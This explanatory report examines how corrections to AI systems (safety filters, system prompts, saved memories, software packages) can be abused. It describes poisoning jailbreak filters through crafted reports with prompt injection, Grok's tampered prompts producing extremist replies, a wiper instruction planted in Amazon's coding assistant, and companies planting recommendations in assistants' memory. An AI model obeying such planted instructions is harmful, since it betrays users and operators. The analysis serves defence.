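Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a more recent case. The company suspended its model Claude Fable 5 for all users on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had trained a new filter in response to a jailbreak described in an Amazon report. The filter blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

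Some of these false alarms were deliberate, because Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An older model handles the blocked requests, so the user may still get an answer after a false alarm. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests.

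An operator who expects a few more false alarms after each repair might not suspect that an attacker has caused some of them.

### How a few crafted reports can poison a filter

Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026, presented at ICML) that an attacker can poison rapid response through the jailbreak reports it learns from. The attacker in their experiments can submit reports but can't change the developer's harmless examples or the labels in the training data.

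Each crafted report has to contain a real jailbreak, or the developer would discard it. Checking for a real jailbreak provided almost no protection, since an automatic judge classified 97% of the crafted reports as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

The training set had 6,000 samples. Half were harmless requests from real chatbot users, and half were variants that a model wrote from 900 reported jailbreaks. About 18 crafted reports were enough to poison up to 1% of the set.

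At that rate, the filter wrongly flagged up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless request, such as multiple-choice questions. A filter retrained on clean reports raised almost no false alarms. The false-alarm rate on legal questions was 98% when professional law was the target, and the average across five target subjects was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% on other subjects.

Huang and colleagues also targeted a company's product by name. One poisoned filter blocked 95% of harmless requests mentioning ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those mentioning Claude or Gemini. Someone could use such an attack to harm a competitor, as in the spam-filter attack that blocked a rival's bid.

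The results for everyday requests in general are less clear. The paper reports false-alarm rates of 39% to 50% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but elsewhere reports up to 88% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Huang and colleagues also showed that poisoning could make the filter miss harmful requests.

A narrow attack could be hard to notice in overall statistics. Suppose legal questions make up 0.1% of traffic and the filter normally blocks 0.38% of all requests. Blocking 98% of the legal questions would raise the overall block rate to only about 0.48%. An operator would need to track false alarms separately by subject and format to detect this.

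In these experiments, Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a filter whose weights anyone can download, and wrote the variants with Google's Gemini models. They didn't attack a company's working system, so the number of reports needed there could be quite different.

### Amplification

Rapid response amplifies a crafted report by turning it into several training examples. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the model wrote 1,000 variants from 300 reports of each jailbreak type, or about 3.3 per report. At that rate, the 18 crafted reports would produce about 60 poisoned examples, or 1% of 6,000. That figure is an upper limit because the attack didn't always affect the model writing the variants.

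Huang and colleagues also warn that one report can become hundreds of poisoned examples. This doesn't match their own set-up, but it could happen when a developer has very few reports. In Peng and colleagues' main test, a single report was the source for all 1,000 attempts to write variants of its type of jailbreak.

The table assumes that the developer always produces 1,000 variants of a jailbreak type, divides them evenly among the reports and adds them to a training set of 6,000. It also assumes that every variant of a crafted report is poisoned.

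| Reports of this type | Variants per report | Crafted reports needed for 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 | 33 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 18 |

Each report has the most influence just after the jailbreak appears, when the developer has seen only a few examples. Waiting for more reports reduces that influence but leaves the jailbreak working in the meantime. Waiting helps only if most of the new reports are honest, since an attacker who keeps supplying 6% of them can still reach the 1% rate.

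The developer could instead write fewer variants from each report. That would limit the damage from a report crafted by an attacker, but it would give up some of the protection that reduced successful attacks from 12% to 1.3% in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

Adding more harmless examples may not help much either. The attack on everyday requests succeeded even though half the training set was harmless requests from the same source. Huang and colleagues think harmless data might have to outnumber the poisoned examples by orders of magnitude, which could slow the response to new jailbreaks. Experiments on language models have also found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

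### Screening reports and hardening the writer

The strongest false-alarm attacks relied on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it is only supposed to process. In tests that targeted AI assistants by name, attacks without prompt injection caused false alarms on only 6% to 9.5% of the targeted requests. Huang and colleagues therefore tested two defences against prompt injection.

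One defense was a separate language model that screened every report before the variant writer saw it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Results varied with the target, and for attacks aimed at coding requests it missed 24.1%.

Screening can still save a lot of human work. If 10 of 1,000 reports are poisoned, this screen would flag about 9 of them along with 38 clean ones. A person could check those 47 reports instead of all 1,000, and about one poisoned report would get through. An attacker who needed to get 18 poisoned reports through would have to submit about 175. The large number of flagged reports should alert the operator.

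Discarding a suspicious report is safer than trying to repair it. When Huang and colleagues tried to remove the malicious part of reports that the screen had correctly flagged, 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the attack. Losing a few genuine reports does little harm if other people have reported the same jailbreak.

The other defence replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In a test that targeted only professional law, this reduced false alarms on legal questions from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues don't report how well the resulting filter caught jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether the change improved the filter overall.

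Huang and colleagues warn that a determined attacker would probably do better against both defences. Their tests used fixed, handwritten attacks, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked. Other researchers have already broken SecAlign and several detectors this way. The 10.3% and 0% figures were measured against known attacks, so an operator shouldn't treat them as expected failure rates against an attacker who adapts.

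### Do speed, generalisation and robustness conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that rapid-response systems can't combine fast adaptation, strong generalisation and robustness to poisoning. They use "generalisation" mainly to mean that the filter still accepts harmless requests it hasn't seen before. They don't prove that the three are incompatible, and their test of SecAlign suggests that changing the variant writer can make the system much more robust without adding a long delay.

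Retraining a safety filter quickly on new jailbreaks involves a trade-off. To respond quickly, a developer has to learn from very few reports, and to block unfamiliar versions of an attack, it has to write many variants from each. Every accepted report therefore has a large influence on the filter, which an attacker could exploit. Slowing down doesn't remove this weakness unless someone examines the reports in the meantime.

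Researchers still disagree about whether a more robust variant writer would produce less useful variants. Huang and colleagues expect that a specialised paraphrasing model would do worse than a leading general model. Peng and colleagues' results suggest the loss could be modest, since their main writer was a 70-billion-weight Llama model and they found only limited gains from stronger ones. SecAlign is also based on a Llama model of that size, but someone still needs to test whether a filter trained on its variants catches as many jailbreaks.

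The best practical evidence against a strict conflict comes from Sangfor, the security company whose filter adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. Ming and colleagues report that its system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to human staff after two failed attempts.

Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming each threat and preparing the evidence. Writing the examples then takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. Without the human review, a typical repair would take 14 hours instead of 16, so keeping it slows Sangfor only a little. These times don't include the time before anyone notices the threat.

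Several other features of the system should make poisoning harder:

- **More evidence.** Sangfor collects at least 30 examples of a threat before retraining, so no single report supplies all the evidence.
- **Its own source material.** For a new jailbreak type, the writer learns the style from the reported examples and applies it to harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's own collection. Each request keeps its original label, which gives a crafted report less control over the training data.
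- **A check on the variants.** Another model checks whether the examples labelled harmful really are harmful and sends back any errors. This could catch ordinary legal questions labelled as jailbreaks, although a crafted report might mislead this model too, because it reads the same evidence.
- **Training from the base model.** Each new version starts from the original base model instead of the previous filter, so Sangfor can discard a bad update completely. But it keeps the examples from earlier rounds, and poison that nobody notices would affect every later version until someone removed it.

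The filter also worked well on three published attacks that Sangfor hadn't used in training, scoring between 92 and 97 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. Its results on general safety tests stayed roughly level over six updates.

The system's resistance to poisoning is less certain. Ming and colleagues say that human confirmation makes it "hard to poison", but they didn't test it against a poisoning attack. A reviewer who checks only that a reported jailbreak works would accept one crafted to poison the system, so reviewers also have to look for signs of prompt injection.

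Sangfor's release gate has a similar gap. A filter must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. A filter that blocked nearly all legal questions could still pass if the tests contained none. Comparing the old and new filters on live traffic, as Bursztein advises for spam filters, could reveal the problem.

Anthropic's response time depends partly on whether a jailbreak is already public, and its draft severity scale gives public jailbreaks the highest score for ease of discovery. An attacker could therefore publish a crafted jailbreak to make it look urgent, so urgent reports need the same screening as any others.

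These checks needn't delay a repair much. Anthropic could train and evaluate a new filter within three hours, but deploying it sometimes took days. Staff could use part of the deployment period to inspect the reports and a sample of the variants, and stop the release if they found a problem.

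## Instructions that take effect at once: Grok's system prompt and assistants' saved memories

Deploying a retrained safety filter can take days, but changing a system prompt takes minutes, because the program that runs a chatbot sends the prompt to the model with every request. Restoring the old wording is just as quick. This is why OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt first when it needed to reduce the model's flattery.

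A malicious change spreads just as fast. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, point out that a malicious instruction in one user's message affects only that request or similar ones, whereas one in the system prompt can affect every later user. They define the attack formally. If *s* is the original prompt, *s*′ is the poisoned one and *f* is the model's response, then there is some set of user messages *X* for which:

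*f*(*s*′, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*

A larger set means a wider attack. An honest correction also fits this definition, because it is meant to change some of the answers. To tell a correction from an attack, a reviewer has to judge what the new text will do and whether the company wants that.

A poisoned prompt can be hard to spot even for someone reading it. In one of Guo and Cai's examples, the prompt contains worked arithmetic problems with correct answers but bad reasoning, such as "9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7." A reviewer who checked only the answers would approve it, but the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that 7.18 is greater than 7.8.

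### Three changes to Grok in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, where it replies publicly to users' posts. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and several pointed out the new line, but only after it had gone live. According to Fortune (2025), Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the company reverted the change immediately after users pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". Babuschkin also wrote that the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

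Somebody made the second change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, altering the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as business software. Users and journalists shared screenshots. In a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had "circumvented" the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person responsible, explain how they had avoided review or say when it had reversed the change.

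xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. And a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock to deal with problems that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code supplying the bot's instructions accidentally restored a set of old ones at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The old instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it began echoing extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok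 chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still talk to Grok privately.

The published prompts were little help in identifying the instructions xAI blamed in July. One of these told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text had never appeared in the prompts on GitHub, which xAI updated by hand. He had previously suspected a different line, from the published prompts, about not avoiding politically incorrect claims.

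The old instructions may not fully explain the behavior either. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* includes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt couldn't make other companies' models behave like this. If Bicking is right, xAI's safety training was also weak, and a bad instruction does more damage to a model with weak training.

xAI also used the channel well that month. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". By 15 July, xAI had added instructions against both habits and posted the changes on GitHub. It soon had to extend one of them. A model can apply a written rule too narrowly, so a quick correction often needs another.

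### Whether xAI's promises held

The promise to publish prompts seems to have lapsed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products. But at the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub collection, showed no changes in the previous six months. In late April, Willison had called Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts unchanged for that long, given how often it edited them in July 2025.

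Outsiders can't tell whether staff can still avoid review. xAI described the July update as a mistake, not an unauthorised change, so reviewers may well have approved it. Someone reading the new code might not have realised that it would bring back old instructions. A better review process would let reviewers compare the complete text the model will receive with the text it receives now. xAI could also publish the complete text automatically, as Willison recommended.

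Monitoring had mixed results at best. The July failure lasted 16 hours even though Grok was posting in public and xAI had promised a round-the-clock monitoring team in May. In August 2026, International Business Times UK (2026) reported that users had got Grok to post offensive messages, including a call to assassinate Musk, by asking it to repeat text from their profiles. Nobody had changed the prompt this time, but the team was supposed to catch answers like these.

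xAI's record with another correction channel is also poor. Its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it, as DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported that August.

A staged rollout would have limited the damage in July. If xAI had first applied the update to 1% of Grok's replies, it would have produced about as many bad replies in 16 hours as it did in ten minutes at full scale. But fewer people would have seen them, so xAI's staff would have had to read a sample themselves to find the problem.

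Such a trial needn't delay an emergency repair. An operator can let any staff member on duty restore the last prompt that worked, while requiring a second person to approve new text. Only that version should be exempt, since the July failure came from instructions xAI had already retired.

### A destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Instructions can also reach a model inside a software update. In July 2025, an outsider added an instruction to the code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the code editor VS Code. It was an instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. People had installed the assistant more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's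 "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

The assistant's code was public, and anyone could propose a change. A proposal normally has no effect until a project maintainer accepts it. But Amazon's build system automatically ran some proposals to test them, and it held an access token, a kind of password, that allowed changes to the project's code. Amazon's cloud division confirmed that the attacker had obtained this token through the build system (AWS, 2025). The attacker could then add code without a maintainer's approval.

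Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together most of these times from public records:

| Time (UTC, July 2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker finishes adding the malicious code |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases it in version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removes the code from the project |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
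| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | Amazon publishes a security bulletin |

Nobody caught the instruction in the four days before the code was released, so the delay gave no protection. Automated tests were unlikely to find it because the attacker had made it appear only in official builds. A test of the finished product, as users would download it, would have been more likely to find it.

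The faulty version was then available for about 31 hours. It did little harm because the attacker had made a mistake in the code. Neither AWS nor the security company Wiz credits a safeguard. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo.

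Amazon couldn't undo this release the way a company can restore a prompt on its own servers, because copies remained on users' machines. It withdrew version 1.84.0, but people who had already installed it had to update. Amazon published a bulletin telling them to do so five days after it released the clean version and about 11 hours after the news story.

AWS revoked the token, strengthened its build system and advised customers not to build strangers' proposals automatically. But the new protection missed one of the places where the build system kept its credentials, and in August 2025 Wiz found that outsiders could still take control of several other Amazon projects, including a library that Wiz estimated was present in 66% of cloud environments. Amazon fixed the main flaw within 48 hours, and AWS (2026) said, based on its logs, that nobody else had exploited it. AWS has since added an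 option to hold a stranger's proposal until a maintainer approves the build.

The Amazon attacker needed stolen credentials to insert an instruction. Saved memories are easier to add, because an assistant is designed to accept them from ordinary conversation.

### Recommendations planted in memory

A bad saved memory affects only one account, and the account's owner can delete it. Saved memories therefore seem safe enough without a hold, as long as the owner wrote them or at least knows they are there.

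Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request. The request asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests put entire advertisements into the assistant's memory.

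These are counts of companies' attempts to plant memories. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant saved the instruction, so the findings don't show how many users' assistants are giving biased advice as a result. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Attempts could easily become more common, because free tools now generate the buttons for any website.

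A planted memory can last a long time because its effects look like ordinary advice. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company it was told to favour, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions. The whole firm bears the cost of one poisoned account, so the number of accounts understates the scope of an attack when the user makes decisions for other people.

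A planted memory can also help a second attacker. If it makes an assistant trust a website, the assistant may also trust the comments under an article there, where anyone can write.

### When people or agents share a memory

A team that shares one memory loses some of the protection of narrow scope. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of clicking a link that plants a false entry. If 100 people have separate memories, on average one of them is affected. If they share a memory, the chance that at least one person plants the entry is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and then it affects everyone.

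| Team size | Average number affected, separate memories | Average number affected, shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The cost model gives a similar answer about delay. Say that an entry helps only the person who wrote it, and holding it costs that person 1 an hour. One entry in a thousand is malicious, a malicious entry costs each affected person 1,000, and detection takes 12 hours on average. For *n* people, the best hold is:

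*T*\* = 12 × ln(*n*/12) hours

Under the formula, teams of 12 or fewer should not hold entries. A team of 100 should hold each entry for about 25 hours, and a team of 1,000 for about 53. If an entry helps the whole team, delaying it loses more of the benefit, so the best hold is shorter. A large team might also notice a bad entry sooner, if its members can see the memory's contents and don't all assume that a colleague added the entry for a good reason.

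Software agents that share a memory create two further problems. An agent may read a false entry and save conclusions based on it as new entries. Deleting the original then leaves those conclusions in place, so the operator needs a record of which entries each conclusion was based on. Several agents may also agree only because they read the same entry, and a person checking their work could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

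Agents also save memory entries too fast for people to approve each one. If 200 agents each save five entries an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per entry, the operator needs more than eight reviewers working without a break.

### Confirmation, source labels and expiry dates

A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve each memory before the assistant saves it. This adds only a few seconds and would stop many planted memories if the prompt showed the exact text, because someone who asked for a summary has no reason to approve an advertisement. But people tend to approve such prompts without reading them when they see them often, so an assistant could ask only when the text comes from an outside source, recommends a company, or concerns health or money.

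To do this, the assistant has to know where the text came from. One of Microsoft's defences separates the user's instructions from outside content, such as a web page the assistant is reading. The summary buttons blur this distinction by putting a company's words in the box where the user normally types. Labelling those words only as "from the user" would be misleading, so the label should also record that a link filled in the request and which website the link was on.

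Accurate labels don't stop an assistant from saving a bad memory, but they make the memory easier to find and remove. A user who discovers one planted entry could delete every other entry from the same website. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, which may help. But a poisoned assistant could give plausible reasons without mentioning the memory, so checking the stored entries is more reliable.

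An expiry date limits the damage from entries that nobody notices. If people take *D* days on average to find a bad memory, at a constant rate, and every memory expires after *E* days, the average time a bad one stays active is:

*D* × (1 − e^(−*E*/*D*))

With a 30-day expiry, a memory that would take 200 days on average to find stays active for an average of 28 days. If people usually find bad memories within five days, the same expiry makes almost no difference. Expiry therefore suits planted recommendations, which are hard to notice. But it also deletes genuine corrections, which could be dangerous if the user had told the assistant about an allergy. And a company can plant its entry again whenever the user clicks another of its buttons. A sensible compromise is to let memories from links and documents expire while keeping those the user typed or explicitly confirmed.

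A shared memory needs a stricter check, but the person making a correction doesn't have to wait for it. The assistant can apply a new entry immediately for that person and share it with the team only after a colleague approves it. Until then, a planted entry affects one person instead of the whole team.

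## Software packages: waiting days before accepting an update

The destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant reached users because an outsider had stolen the means to change Amazon's code. Most AI products also contain a lot of code from packages, which are pieces of reusable code that other people publish on public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package can depend on other packages, so a single product may rely on code from hundreds of strangers. When one of them publishes a new version, every product that uses the package may receive a correction that its developers didn't request.

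### How an update becomes an attack

If a developer installs a package without naming an exact version, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible version. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact versions a project uses. Bots such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new versions and propose updates to the lockfile through pull requests, which the project's developers can accept or reject. Many projects automatically install the proposed version to test it, so its code can run before anyone has read it.

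Some projects accept updates without waiting for a person to review them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which other automated tools accepted about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests, and 56% of the schedules that developers set for Dependabot were daily.

A registry checks that a new version comes from an authorised account, but it can't detect whether the person using the account is its owner or a thief. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing their login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages together are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week, and the malicious versions were live for roughly two hours. That rate implies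 about 24 million downloads in two hours. Probably far fewer were malicious, since a project with a lockfile keeps requesting the old version until someone updates the lockfile.

### Four attacks in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. In a statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the company said it believed the attacker had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its build system ran automatically. The attack didn't reach customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs,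 because LiteLLM had locked the packages inside it to specific versions.

LiteLLM then paused new releases while it reviewed its release process. Its *Security Update* (2026) announced the next clean version on 30 March, so users who needed an ordinary bug fix had to wait six days.

On 31 March, an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for sending web requests. npm removed them within hours, according to GitHub.

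Nx Console is a code editor extension that developers use to manage large projects. In May, a malicious version was available for 18 minutes.

On 29 October, tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace Cursor runs for its code editor. Cursor's *Security notice* says they were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes a security researcher who warned that anyone with automatic updates turned on could have received the malicious version.

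Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to its computing supplier, Fireworks AI. The key opened a store of recorded coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A few of the recordings contained users' passwords or keys. The attacker used these to reach other Cursor systems, found another credential there, and used it to put the tampered copies on the server that delivers extensions, without needing Anthropic's publishing account. Data collected for one correction channel, model training, therefore helped the attacker take over another, extension updates.

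A one-day wait would have outlasted all four attacks, but it might not have protected everyone in the Cursor case. A cooldown normally relies on the registry's publication date. An attacker who controls the delivery server could replace the file for a version that is already a week old, and the cooldown would let it through. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 as malicious, but its later account added 2.1.312. A lockfile that records a fingerprint of each file would catch a replaced file because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

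### The evidence for waiting

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff published a blog post that made cooldowns popular. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the post and the argument that followed. Woodruff measured how long ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 went undetected. Eight were detected in less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have outlasted them. A 14-day cooldown would have outlasted nine.

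Ten attacks is a small sample, so even if Woodruff had chosen them at random, the true share lasting less than a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed yet, which last the longest.

GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived ones. Its database also recorded more than 6,500 malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, up from roughly 6,200 the year before. This shows that attacks are common, but it is weak evidence for any particular hold time, because the total doesn't show how long each package was live or how many were updates to trusted packages. Attackers often publish new packages with names that resemble popular ones, and a cooldown on updates does little against those once they are a few days old.

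On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's routine updates. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, developers can choose another period or opt out, and security updates still open immediately. GitHub chose three days to give people time to catch most malicious releases without delaying updates more than necessary.

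Other services have chosen very different waiting periods. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before proposing automatic upgrades. Microsoft's VS Code waits two hours before updating most extensions, which is much longer than the Nx Console attack lasted but much shorter than the attack in Cursor's marketplace lasted.

Before GitHub changed the default, few projects had chosen to wait. Among the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 that were active and used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of these, about 9%, adopted a cooldown. None had dropped it completely by the end of the study. Among settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days.

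Developers may have copied the seven-day figure more often than they worked it out. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only stated reason, they were responding to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. Woodruff created zizmor, which by default warns about any cooldown shorter than seven days. The popularity of seven days may therefore largely reflect Woodruff's recommendation. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't establish three or seven days as the best period.

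A cooldown also protects only the tools that apply it. Even if a project sets a seven-day cooldown, a developer who installs LiteLLM by hand outside that project can still get a version published minutes ago.

### What waiting costs

Security fixes already reach many projects late. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in packages on Maven, the main registry for Java. Of the 1,677 project updates to a fixed version that could be dated, 85.3% came after the vulnerability had appeared in the US government's public database. The median delay among those updates was 88.1 days from publication.

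Routine automatic updates went with much shorter delays:

| Dependabot at the time of the update | Cases | Median time from fixed release to update |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 days |
| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days |
| Routine version updates | 142 | 10.4 days |

Teams that set up routine updates are probably more careful in other ways, which may explain some of the difference. The figures also cover under 4% of the cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable package. But if a seven-day cooldown added seven days to the median, projects with routine updates would still install fixes after about 17 days, far sooner than projects without Dependabot. A team that would otherwise refuse automatic updates could gain much more from turning them on than it would lose to a cooldown.

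The delay still matters because many security fixes don't look like security fixes. Hasan and colleagues classified 361 of the 832 fixes as silent, meaning the public record of the change didn't mention a vulnerability. Package maintainers often leave it out deliberately, to protect users until the fix is widely available. In about 82% of the cases with known dates, the fixed version came out before the vulnerability appeared in the database.

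Dependabot can exempt a security fix from the new default three-day wait only after someone has published an advisory about it. Until then, the fix waits like any other new version, so GitHub's claim in its announcement that "critical fixes are never delayed" is too strong. During the wait, someone who studies the change may work out what it repairs and attack projects that haven't installed it. A commenter on Brockmeier's article argued that language models now make this very quick.

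Hasan and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often the extra days would matter. In the two most common sequences in which a project installed the fix before the vulnerability became public, 44 of 103 updates came a week or less before publication. Waiting seven more days would have delayed those 44 updates until publication or later. This overstates how much a cooldown would affect a bot, since developers made some of these updates by hand.

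### Abuse of the security fast lane

If security fixes can skip the wait, an attacker has a reason to present a malicious release as one. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how easily this would work. One pointed out that anyone can report a vulnerability. Another replied that an attacker would hardly want to draw attention to a malicious upload by attaching a public security notice.

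The reply is convincing when the vulnerability is invented, because people who investigate it will find nothing. It is weaker when the vulnerability is real, because the release that fixes it can also contain malicious code. Dependabot's security updates rely on advisories that GitHub has reviewed, which should stop most false claims, but confirming a vulnerability is a different task from examining the release that fixes it. Companies that confirm reported jailbreaks before retraining a safety filter face the same problem.

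An update's version number can also shorten the wait. By convention, a change to the last part of the number marks a small repair, or patch. A minority of the projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study set separate waits for different kinds of update, with a median of 21 days for major versions and three for patches. But the publisher chooses the number, so an attacker can label a malicious update as a patch. Both malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were numbered as patches.

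Package managers handle urgent fixes differently. Hex, which serves the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown automatically if the installed version has a known vulnerability. An experimental feature in Cargo, which serves Rust, instead requires the developer to name the exact version to install early. Cargo's approach takes more work but is harder to abuse, because a developer has to choose that particular release and can inspect it first. It also leaves no standing exemption that an attacker could use later.

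Another of Brockmeier's readers argued that some vulnerabilities need fixing within minutes because attackers can exploit them automatically on a huge scale, while others are much slower to exploit. If attackers can reach only 1% of vulnerable sites each day, a site that waits a week has about a 7% chance of being attacked. But a different reader pointed out that most users can't judge which kind they are facing and have to trust the publisher's advice.

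### Who finds the attack if everyone waits?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns work because other people install the malicious version first. Paterson calls those people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and doubts that an entire community can adopt cooldowns. Beattie and colleagues conceded a similar point about delaying security patches.

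Brockmeier reports two replies from Woodruff. The first is that security companies have a financial incentive to find malicious packages quickly and can scan a release without waiting for a victim. The second is that it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people will always want the newest version.

The strength of these replies depends on whether scanners can detect the attack. Suppose that scanners find a malicious release after 12 hours on average, however few people install it. Suppose also that users would find it after 4 hours on average if everybody installed it at once, and proportionally more slowly if only a share *u* did. The combined detection rate per hour is then:

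*λ* = 1/12 + *u*/4

If the malicious code gets past the scanners, the first term disappears. The table uses these invented rates with a three-day cooldown.

| Share who install at once | Mean detection time, with scanners | Undetected after 3 days | Mean detection time, scanners miss it | Undetected after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 hours | almost none | 4 hours | almost none |
| 10% | 9 hours | 0.04% | 40 hours | 17% |
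| 1% | 12 hours | 0.2% | 400 hours | 84% |
| None | 12 hours | 0.2% | never | 100% |

When scanners can recognise the attack, Woodruff is right, and a cooldown works well even if everybody uses one. Otherwise, Paterson's objection is practical as well as moral, because every project that starts waiting slows detection for the rest.

Automated scanners catch many malicious packages, but *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the AI research company FutureSearch, says the company was the first to report the LiteLLM attack to PyPI. GitHub's new default may have removed many early users at once, since Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of automated dependency management on GitHub, according to research that Tanaka and colleagues cite. Comparing how long attacks lasted before and after July 2026 would be useful.

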